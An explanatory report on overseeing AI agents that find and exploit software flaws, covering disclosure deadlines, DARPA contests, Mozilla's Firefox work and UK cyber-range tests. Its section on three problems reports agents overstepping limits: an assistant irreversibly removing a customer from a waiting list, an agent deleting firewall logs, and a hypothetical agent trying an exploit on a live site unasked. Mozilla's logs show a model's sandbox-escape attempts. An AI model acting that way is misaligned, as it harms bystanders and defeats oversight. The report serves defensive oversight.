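# Overseeing AI agents that find and exploit software vulnerabilities faster than people can review

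## What is there to oversee when an AI agent looks for software flaws?

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not allow. An attacker can use one to read private data, take over the computer or, where that computer runs machinery, cause physical injury. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of flaws, also includes bad settings and unexpected interactions between systems, but here the word means only a flaw in software.

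An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's makers do not yet know about it. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* includes "zero day" among the field's ambiguous terms, so it helps to use one meaning consistently.

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through many steps on its own. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* distinguishes agents, which complete such tasks on someone's behalf, from systems that only answer questions. A program called a scaffold passes the model's output to the tools and returns the results. A person supplies an aim, such as finding flaws in a given program, and the agent chooses the commands, which may number in the hundreds. Oversight covers whatever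 lets people decide, limit, stop or correct what the agent does as it works.

### One flaw, from search to repair

In an invented example, two volunteers maintain an open-source library, free for anyone to read and reuse, that makes thumbnails from photographs. As maintainers, they decide which changes the project accepts. A few thousand websites and a hospital's records system use the library. One of its functions doesn't check the size stated in a photograph file, so a false size makes the library write to memory it shouldn't.

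When a security team wants an agent to examine the library, a person chooses the target before the agent runs. If the code is open source, the team can simply download a copy and let the agent work in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems. Testing websites that run the library requires their owners' permission. Owners who welcome outside testers publish a policy, and CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, describes what to include. The policy should name the acts it forbids, such as copying data or changing the system, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow it in good faith. The guide recommends making the scope as wide as possible,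 because attackers won't respect its limits, but it also recommends that testers exploit a flaw only as far as they must to confirm that it exists.

The agent then reads the code, suspects a flaw in the size function and builds a file to test for it. The file crashes the library. It is a proof of vulnerability, an input that visibly triggers the flaw when the program runs, so a machine can confirm the flaw without relying on the agent's word. The crash alone is not an attack, so to show how bad the flaw is, the agent may go on to build an exploit, in this case a photograph that gives control of the server to whoever uploads it.

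A person has traditionally taken over here for triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. Severity depends partly on facts outside the code, such as whether photographs come only from the hospital's own cameras or, as with the websites, from anyone. CISA tells suppliers not to assume that customers have switched on the protections available to them. The finder and the maintainer can also disagree about the severity rating. The AI company Anthropic, whose models search open-source software on a large scale, generally defers to the maintainer, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

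Someone on the team now decides to send the maintainers a private report, perhaps with a patch the agent has drafted. A maintainer decides whether to accept the patch, which might stop the software from handling legitimate photographs properly, or close one route to the flaw and leave another open. CISA suggests that whoever writes the fix should have the finder check it, and should also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product. The maintainers then release a new version and publish an advisory, usually with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

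None of this protects the hospital until its own technicians install the new version. They may want to test it first, since a failure of the records system would also be dangerous. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which maps each phase to the people who act in it, assigns deployment to the deployer alone, so the finder, maintainer and coordinator can only wait.

### What nobody can take back

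The steps differ a great deal in what it costs to reverse them.

| Step | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|
| Searching and testing on a private copy | Delete the sandbox and start again |
| Testing on a live system | Backups may restore altered data; nothing recalls private data that has leaked, or returns hours of lost service |
| Sending a private report | Nothing makes the recipients forget it, and a false report has already cost them time |
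| Accepting a patch | Before release, the maintainers can revert the change at little cost |
| Releasing the patch | A later version can correct a bad patch, but anyone can already compare the old code with the new |
| Publishing the details | Nothing |
| Installing the patch | The operator can go back to the old version, and the flaw comes back with it |

Most of the irreversible entries concern information, such as a message sent to the wrong address. A team can throw away failed experiments in a sandbox, so having a person approve each one adds delay and very little safety. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) follows the same reasoning. The guidance, written jointly by six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, asks organisations to sort an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.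 It asks them to require human approval before actions where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.

A reversible error can still do permanent damage if nobody notices it in time to undo it. The time between a harmful action and someone noticing it is called the detection delay. A bad patch is easy to revert on the day a maintainer accepts it, but six weeks later it may be running on a hospital's computers.

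### Why defenders and attackers want the same agent

Every step before the private report would be the same for an attacker. Someone who wanted the hospital's records could have an agent run the same search, get the same crash and build the same exploit. The UK AI Security Institute calls such skills dual-use, and its tests of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in code measure a skill that helps both attackers and defenders.

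An attacker, though, can stop once they have an exploit, while the defender still has to convince two volunteers, wait for a release and hope that several thousand operators install it. The patch also helps attackers find the flaw, because it shows which lines changed. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) writes for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, that AI models have greatly cut the time attackers need to get from a patch to an exploit. She considers zero "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of that time. By her account, users are therefore exposed for nearly all of the patch gap, the time between a fix being available and a user installing it.

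The field handles this conflict over information through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately first and publishes later. Publishing immediately would tell attackers about a flaw that has no fix, while never publishing would leave users unaware of it and the maintainers without a deadline. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes a process of gathering information from finders, sharing it among the people who need it, and then disclosing the flaw and its remedy to the public.

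The private period conventionally lasts about 90 days. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual terms as 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, around 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. Project Zero's version, which Willis (2025) described as "90+30", gave the maker 90 days to fix the flaw and users 30 days to adopt a patch that arrived before the deadline.

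In November 2026 both organisations changed their terms within three days of each other. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report, with no added time for installation, and will cut the period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a period of 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for others, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Both gave similar reasons. The old window assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic says it now sees more rediscovery but gives no figure.

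Anthropic and Silvanovich disagree on two points. Anthropic sets its deadline by severity, while Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage an attacker can do with a flaw, but not whether the attacker will find it. Anthropic also waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. Silvanovich thinks such delays create a false sense of secrecy. If she is right about how fast attackers can read a patch, Anthropic's wait gives little protection against a capable attacker, though it may still slow an attacker without a strong model.

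There are serious arguments against shortening disclosure deadlines quickly. Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden cut would expose users to flaws that nobody had yet fixed. It could also lead makers to fix Project Zero's reports before worse flaws reported by others, and some makers might stop trying to meet the deadline if they thought they couldn't. Project Zero chose a gradual schedule for these reasons. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Shorter deadlines respond to faster attackers, but they also leave people less time to triage the report, accept the patch and test it at the hospital.

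### Three problems that call for different remedies

People often speak of "AI hacking" as one danger. For oversight it helps to separate three.

An authorised agent may go beyond its task. Suppose the team's agent confirms the flaw in the sandbox, then tries the exploit on a real website to see whether it works there, although nobody asked it to and the person who started it meant no harm. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a small real case that ABC News had reported in August. An AI assistant got its user the gym booking requested, but it changed the booking system without the user's explicit approval and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal.

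In misuse, someone with bad intentions directs an agent to attack, and the agent may follow its instructions exactly. The joint guidance from the six agencies gives an invented example from inside a company. An employee asks an agent that installs patches to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the employee has no authority over them. Tighter permissions would have prevented that deletion, but they wouldn't stop an outsider who runs an agent on a private machine and sets its permissions.

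An agent can also do its task properly and still produce more reports than people can check, even if it stays inside the sandbox, its user is honest and most of its findings are real. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had put forward 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. No single action here needs to be forbidden, but the people who can tell a real flaw from a plausible mistake have too little time to review every report.

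A remedy for one of these can make another worse. Requiring a person to approve every command makes it harder for an agent to stray, but the approval requests join the same queue as the reports. If the queue gets long enough, reviewers may start approving commands without reading them, which would remove the protection against straying.

### Before, during and after

The joint guidance recommends human control points during and after a task: mandatory approval for certain decisions, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and auditing and reversal afterwards.

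Under per-action approval, the agent proposes each step and waits for a person to agree before taking it. Under scoped authority, a person gives permission once, in advance, for named targets, actions and times, and the system refuses everything else.

While the agent works, a rate limit caps the number of actions, reports or changes it can make in a given time. A person can also watch and step in. The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency accepts either a "human-in-the-loop", usually someone whose decision the agent must wait for, or a "human-on-the-loop", who supervises and intervenes when necessary. The supervisor must be able to keep up with the agent, but the six agencies warn that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring.

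After the agent has acted, an audit examines the records of what it did. The audit can find a bad patch in time to revert it, but it cannot undo the leak of an exploit. It also needs records that the agent could not alter, so the guidance would prevent agents from writing to their own logs and require a person to approve any request to delete a log. The guidance also has the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

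## How well do automated systems find and fix vulnerabilities?

On 4 August 2016, seven computer systems in Las Vegas spent eleven hours attacking one another's software and repairing their own. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised the event as the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge and called it the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. More than 100 teams had registered. According to Brumley (2018), DARPA wanted to do for computer security what its earlier driverless-car contest had done for vehicles.

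Each system received programs it had never seen. On a closed network, it had to find their flaws, write exploits against its rivals' copies and patch its own. Gizmodo reported that the rules forbade any manual input. A clumsy patch could stop a program from doing its job, and teams that had trouble keeping their programs available hardly ever recovered.

DARPA (2016) confirmed that Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, had the top score. Mayhem then played against people in the hacking contest at the DEF CON convention and finished last, although it was ahead of some human teams at times. The organisers had to adopt the machines' format to let it take part. Programs in that format ran on a special operating system that allowed only seven kinds of request, where an ordinary one allows hundreds. In 2016, machines could carry out the full cycle of finding, exploiting and repairing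 vulnerabilities without people, but only in software written for the purpose.

### Fuzzing, and what a language model adds

Much automated searching relies on fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly on altered inputs and watching for a crash. To fuzz the invented thumbnail library, an engineer first writes a harness, a short program that passes each test photograph to the code under test. The fuzzer starts with some ordinary photographs, called seeds, and changes a few bytes at a time. When an altered photograph makes the library run lines that no earlier one reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further, so the search gradually reaches more of the code. Engineers usually add a sanitizer, a set of checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory, and the input that caused the stop is then a proof of vulnerability.

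A fuzzer works without understanding the program, which limits what it can reach. If the false size sits inside a compressed block, nearly every random change spoils the block, and the library rejects the photograph before running the flawed code. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write a file that unpacks properly. It can also misread the code and report a flaw that isn't there, but running the suspect file exposes that mistake, so the two methods work well together.

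### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA tested the combination in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that it ran with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. This time the organisers used real software, taken from 24 open-source projects written in C or Java, including the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and programs that handle medical images.

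The fullest account is *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge") by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). They studied the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems, and talked to the teams. Some of the researchers had competed in the contest or helped to run it, so they knew it well but weren't independent of it.

The organisers planted most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones but writing new code so that no language model could have seen them in training. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole codebase or six hours to search a single recent change. The final ran for about 143 hours, during which nobody could touch the systems. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

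A proof of vulnerability earned up to two points and a patch up to six, and both were worth half as much by the deadline. Systems could also earn a point for judging whether another tool's alert was genuine, and up to seven for correctly linking everything they had submitted about one flaw. They lost points for wrong links. The organisers then multiplied the score for each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. The penalty was small because the organisers wanted to encourage experiments, but for two volunteers with a queue of reports, a system that is wrong half the time would be a much greater burden than a 6% penalty reflects.

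DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together analysed more than 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. The average had been two hours at the semifinal a year earlier, according to *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that programme manager Andrew Carney showed at the prize-giving.

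Two sets of percentages exist because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the total to 63. The numbers of flaws found and patched did not change.

| Round | Planted flaws | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) |
| Final, as first announced | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) |
| Final, as corrected | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |

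The systems patched 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA's announcement mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems identified.

These rates don't carry over to ordinary software, where nobody knows how many flaws exist. The organisers also made some planted flaws easy to find so that they could test patching. A few were obvious backdoors that a system only had to delete.

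The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws and reported 11 patches, all of the patches being for Java programs. The maintainers of one project had found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws across ten projects, 12 of them patched. Neither account explains the difference. All 15 Java flaws on their list involve a program running out of memory or stack space, or failing to find a component. Such flaws usually let an attacker stop a program but not take it over.

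The price of about $152 per task is for one successful submission of any kind, not only a patch. Carney put total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes, including a great many duplicates. Dividing that total by the 43 planted and 11 real flaws that the systems patched gives about $6,600 per flaw. That is high as an estimate for one system, since seven teams were paying to do the same work, but it leaves out two years of engineers' time.

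### How the finalists' systems worked

All seven systems ran fuzzers, and five teams tried two routes to a proof of vulnerability in parallel. On one route, the language model helped the fuzzer, mainly by writing seed inputs, usually through a small Python program to generate them. On the other route, the model and some conventional analysis tools looked for suspicious places in the code, and an agent then tried to build an input that would trigger a crash there. Most teams passed the agent's failed attempts to the fuzzer, hoping it could turn a near miss into a crash.

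Patching relied much more on the models. An agent studied the crash report, searched the code for the cause, wrote a change, rebuilt the program and ran the triggering input again. If the program still crashed, the agent used what it had learned from the failed patch to try another. Six of the seven systems also ran the project's own tests. Three systems sometimes submitted patches for flaws they couldn't trigger. They held these back until later in the time allowed because a wrong patch would lower their accuracy.

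The teams differed in how much they left to the model. Team Atlanta, which won, ran eight differently designed patching agents because it expected each to succeed on different flaws. Trail of Bits, which came second, used fixed workflows that split the job into small steps, and it avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Theori, which came third, let its agents make most of the decisions.

Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same planted flaws to find out what the language models had contributed. They made the test easier by giving the fuzzer only the harnesses that could reach a flaw, with 16 processor cores for each, up to six hours and three attempts. It triggered 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 flaws that it missed.

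The paper credits language models with most of that gain. One team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, used only plain parallel fuzzing and language models and still found several of the 22. This evidence is indirect, because the contest's logs were incomplete and each system mixed so many methods that nobody can trace most finds to a single method. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system was also examining a recent change to the code, which gave it a strong hint about where to look.

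Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test for patching. They gave two simple agents the input that triggered each of 63 flaws. Both agents used a language model from early 2025, and between them they fixed 36 of the flaws. A patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, so two people had to confirm the fixes by reading the patches, which took two person-weeks.

Basic methods could find roughly half the planted flaws, and the ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, and built most of its lead after the next two systems in the ranking stopped working in the third and fourth of the contest's seven phases. The team 42-b3yond-6ug scored second-highest for finding flaws but earned almost nothing for patches because the code that submitted them had a bug. Another system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs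 of vulnerability for a single flaw and then crashed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only the basic methods would have placed in the top three. Accuracy also mattered, since Theori would have come second if it had not lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions.

In normal use somebody would have restarted the failed systems, so the scores probably understate what these tools can do with a little supervision. The scores also don't reflect a lot of human preparation. Engineers had already written the harnesses and build instructions, many of them for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. Three unscored rounds had also given the teams a chance to correct mistakes. Specialists then reported the real flaws to the maintainers.

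### From the contest to production software

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in software that people depend on. When the offer ended in March 2026, they had found 83 flaws and earned $830,000, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. The flaws were in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. The article does not give the number of false reports or the number of fixes that have reached users, so a success rate can't be calculated.

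People had more to do here than in the contest. DARPA's staff reviewed the teams' proposals for which projects to examine and tracked how the teams dealt with maintainers. The teams also had to rework their systems to write reports that people could read, since the contest had only required data for a scoring program. Trail of Bits built a new system for medical devices, because their software is typically available only as machine code.

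Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to accept the help. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted to go ahead but couldn't get permission.

### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains the increase.

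Mozilla had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read risky parts of its code, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. Results improved with scaffolds that let a model write and run a test for each suspected flaw and discard those it couldn't reproduce. Early in 2026 Anthropic's researchers, using Claude Opus 4.6, helped Mozilla find 22 security flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 148. The same work turned up 90 other bugs, according to Thurrott's *Firefox 150 Arrives With Over 270 More Fixes, Plus New Features*.

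Mozilla then built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. It ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file in a temporary virtual machine. Anthropic later provided an early version of its stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Mozilla ran in the same pipeline. Firefox 150 included fixes for the 271 flaws the model found. One flaw Mozilla has described from this wider effort was 20 years old.

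Of the other 152 fixes in April, 41 were for bugs that outsiders reported and 111 were for bugs that Mozilla found itself. Those 111 were split roughly equally among bugs that Mythos Preview found but whose fixes shipped in other releases, bugs that other models found in the same pipeline, and bugs found with older methods such as fuzzing.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws, even high-severity ones, to take over someone's computer. Mozilla also doesn't generally build exploits to check whether a flaw can be used in an attack. It rates a flaw as high if the crash shows a dangerous kind of memory error, partly to avoid dismissing one that a determined attacker could use, and partly to save time for finding and fixing more.

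The logs also recorded many failed attempts by Mythos Preview to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that human researchers had used in earlier years. Mozilla had since redesigned that part of Firefox.

At Mozilla, the model found the flaws and built the tests that proved them, but people did most of the work after that. They triaged the findings, wrote and reviewed the patches, tested the fixes and managed the releases. They also helped choose which files to search. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla describes long working days over several months. In the DARPA final, by contrast, a machine took each flaw from discovery to patch.

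Mozilla's April announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, says that Mythos Preview is as capable as the best human researchers, that the model found nothing such a researcher couldn't have found, and that defenders can now hope to find every flaw. Its evidence for the last claim is thin. In a later, more detailed account, Mozilla says it has not yet found all the hidden flaws in Firefox.

### Google's and OpenAI's agents

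Google and OpenAI have built similar agents. Big Sleep, a joint project of Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind, found a memory flaw in SQLite in 2024, and the maintainers fixed it before it reached an official release. In August 2025 Google announced the first batch of flaws reported by Big Sleep, 20 in all. The agent had found and reproduced each one by itself, and a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them.

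CodeMender, another Google DeepMind agent, writes patches. In the six months to October 2025, it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. OpenAI announced an agent called Aardvark the same month. Aardvark searches a customer's code, tries to trigger suspected flaws in a sandbox and drafts a patch for a person to review.

### Do newer models find more?

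Anthropic presents the Firefox figures as a more than tenfold increase from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but the search method changed along with the model. Anthropic's researchers did the first search, while the second used Mozilla's new pipeline. Neither company has published what each search cost. Mozilla also says that Opus 4.6 found an impressive number of unknown flaws once it was running in that pipeline, so the first search's count of 22 may be a poor measure of what the older model could do.

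The security writer Bruce Schneier at first called the result "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). By June he was much more critical. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* discusses Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to the model, whose members had by then reported more than ten thousand serious flaws. In that post, Schneier wrote that the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities is "just not true". He also found Anthropic's data odd because so few of the flaws had patches, and he objected that the company wouldn't release the details. The objection is fair, but without those details he can't show that the models are equal either, and his post contains no comparison.

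Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, concludes that there is a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, but that the evidence doesn't show how much better it is at finding flaws. The number of high and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added more. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

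The security company AISLE says that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If someone had already picked out the right piece of code for them, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look. The curl project is a better test, because curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

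Epoch AI takes this to mean that earlier models were already very good at the task. It's also possible that curl had so few flaws left that even a much better model would have found little. A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and budget and count the confirmed flaws each finds. In June, Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models.

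Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's real advantage over older models is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Because the model is good at writing exploits, it can test more of its findings before a person sees them. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. The curl maintainers also remarked on the low number of false alarms, even though false alarms outnumbered real flaws four to one. In code that earlier tools have cleaned up, a reviewer may still have to reject several reports for each flaw worth fixing.

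## What do tests of offensive skill show, and what do they leave out?

A reported flaw can take people days to check, but a program can easily score an exploit by testing whether it gives control of the target. Governments, AI developers and security companies have built many tests of how well agents attack, and many claims about AI hacking are based on them. The results influence who may use a model and how closely its developer monitors those users, so a misleading score can lead to the wrong kind of oversight.

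### Four kinds of test

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent breaks into a small practice target and retrieves a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden inside it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 such tasks at four levels. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could solve the easiest, while the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each task tests particular skills in isolation, and the agent can assume the target is vulnerable because the task's designers made it so.

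Exploit-writing benchmarks give the agent a known flaw, such as the faulty size function in the thumbnail library, and test whether it can build the exploit. *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity*, a post by the security vendor MindFort, describes how ExploitBench does this with serious flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, scored 100%, so the benchmark could not distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI therefore also used a version rebuilt from flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark.

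The scores alone don't show why the rate dropped from 100% to 39%. The model's training data may have included discussions of the older flaws, or even finished exploits for them. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. The lower figure is probably more relevant to an operator, because most people have already installed the patches for old browser flaws. Even that rate is high enough that some attacks on recent flaws will be ready before the patches have reached everyone.

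A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or agents practise attacks. The agent has to combine many steps and use what it learned on one machine to get into the next. This tests planning and persistence, which a single capture-the-flag task barely measures.

Tests in which an agent searches for unknown flaws in real products come closest to what a capable attacker does. The agent gets a goal and a current phone, browser or database, with no flaw planted for it to find. As with curl, a failure may mean only that there was little to find. The testers have to report any zero-day the agent discovers.

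### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both begin after the attacker has gained access to the network.

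In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. None of them finished The Last Ones. The first to do so was Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Since then the results have changed quickly:

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts |
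| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The two Mythos Preview results came about a month apart, under the same model name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* attributes the improvement to a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in training. Anyone relying on the April result to judge what the model could safely do would have been out of date by May. The failure at Cooling Tower was also weak evidence of how the model would handle industrial equipment, because the earlier version got stuck in the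 ordinary office systems that came before it.

Results also varied a lot from run to run. Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps of The Last Ones in its best run and only 11 in its worst. This unevenness matters less to an attacker, who needs only one success, than to a company that wants to use an agent every day. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). On a real network the earlier failures might alert somebody, but the ranges did not penalize the agent for setting off alarms.

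Bowley also doubted the economics. He estimated that a Mythos Preview run would cost about $880, based on the model's price and a guess at how much harder the later steps were. That objection no longer held by November, about seven months later, when GPT-6.2 Astra was solving a much better defended range at a median cost of $168.

That range was Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The office, management and research systems are separate from each other, administrators work from a dedicated computer, and protective software runs on the machines. In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak path for the agent to find, but it planted none in this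 one. The agent started on a computer connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

GPT-5.6 Sol posted the best result on The Last Ones in a July comparison, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 finished runs for GPT-6 Astra. The median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution took 5 hours and 18 minutes and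 cost about $50.

The agent succeeded in all twelve runs, which is good evidence that it is reliable on this network. An agent with a 78% success rate would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But every run attacked the same network, so we can't infer what share of hardened networks the agent could compromise.

The agents also behaved in ways AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer.

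### How far Zero Energy resembles a real company

The network had automatic protective software, but no security team was watching for intruders, and neither a person nor an AI responded to the attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions that helped the agents. One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach protected internal services without first taking over an outer machine, as the test intended. This error made the start of the attack easier, so the result is much better evidence about what an agent can do with some access than about how it would get in from outside. The error doesn't explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol still made no progress.

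Other conditions probably made the task harder than it would be at an ordinary company. Zero Energy was small and tidy, with no forgotten old systems and no employees who might make mistakes. It ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now use cloud services for logins and security, so the result may overstate or understate how well the models would do against them. Larger budgets, better scaffolds or a person steering the agent could have improved the scores. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may matter more for misuse.

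The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. These can include cyber classifiers, which are filters separate from the model that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Testing without safeguards shows what a model can do if they fail or if someone steals the model, but not what an ordinary customer could get it to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose the requests, and determined attackers may come up with others. In addition to the model's refusals, OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

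### The effect of a larger budget

Every test stops the agent at some point, usually after a set number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The limit keeps costs down and makes models comparable. It used to matter little, because older agents lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a failure, and extra tokens mostly added expense.

On AISI's two ranges, each tenfold increase in tokens now adds roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of levelling off. The Decoder reports in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* that no model has solved The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and that newer models gain much more from a larger budget than older ones. A model may therefore fail a test only because the testers' budget was too small. State-backed attackers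 can afford more than most testers, and so can many criminals, since the costs are in the hundreds of dollars.

This affects AISI's best-known measure of progress, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is how long it would take a human expert. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the time horizon from the model's success rates across all the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

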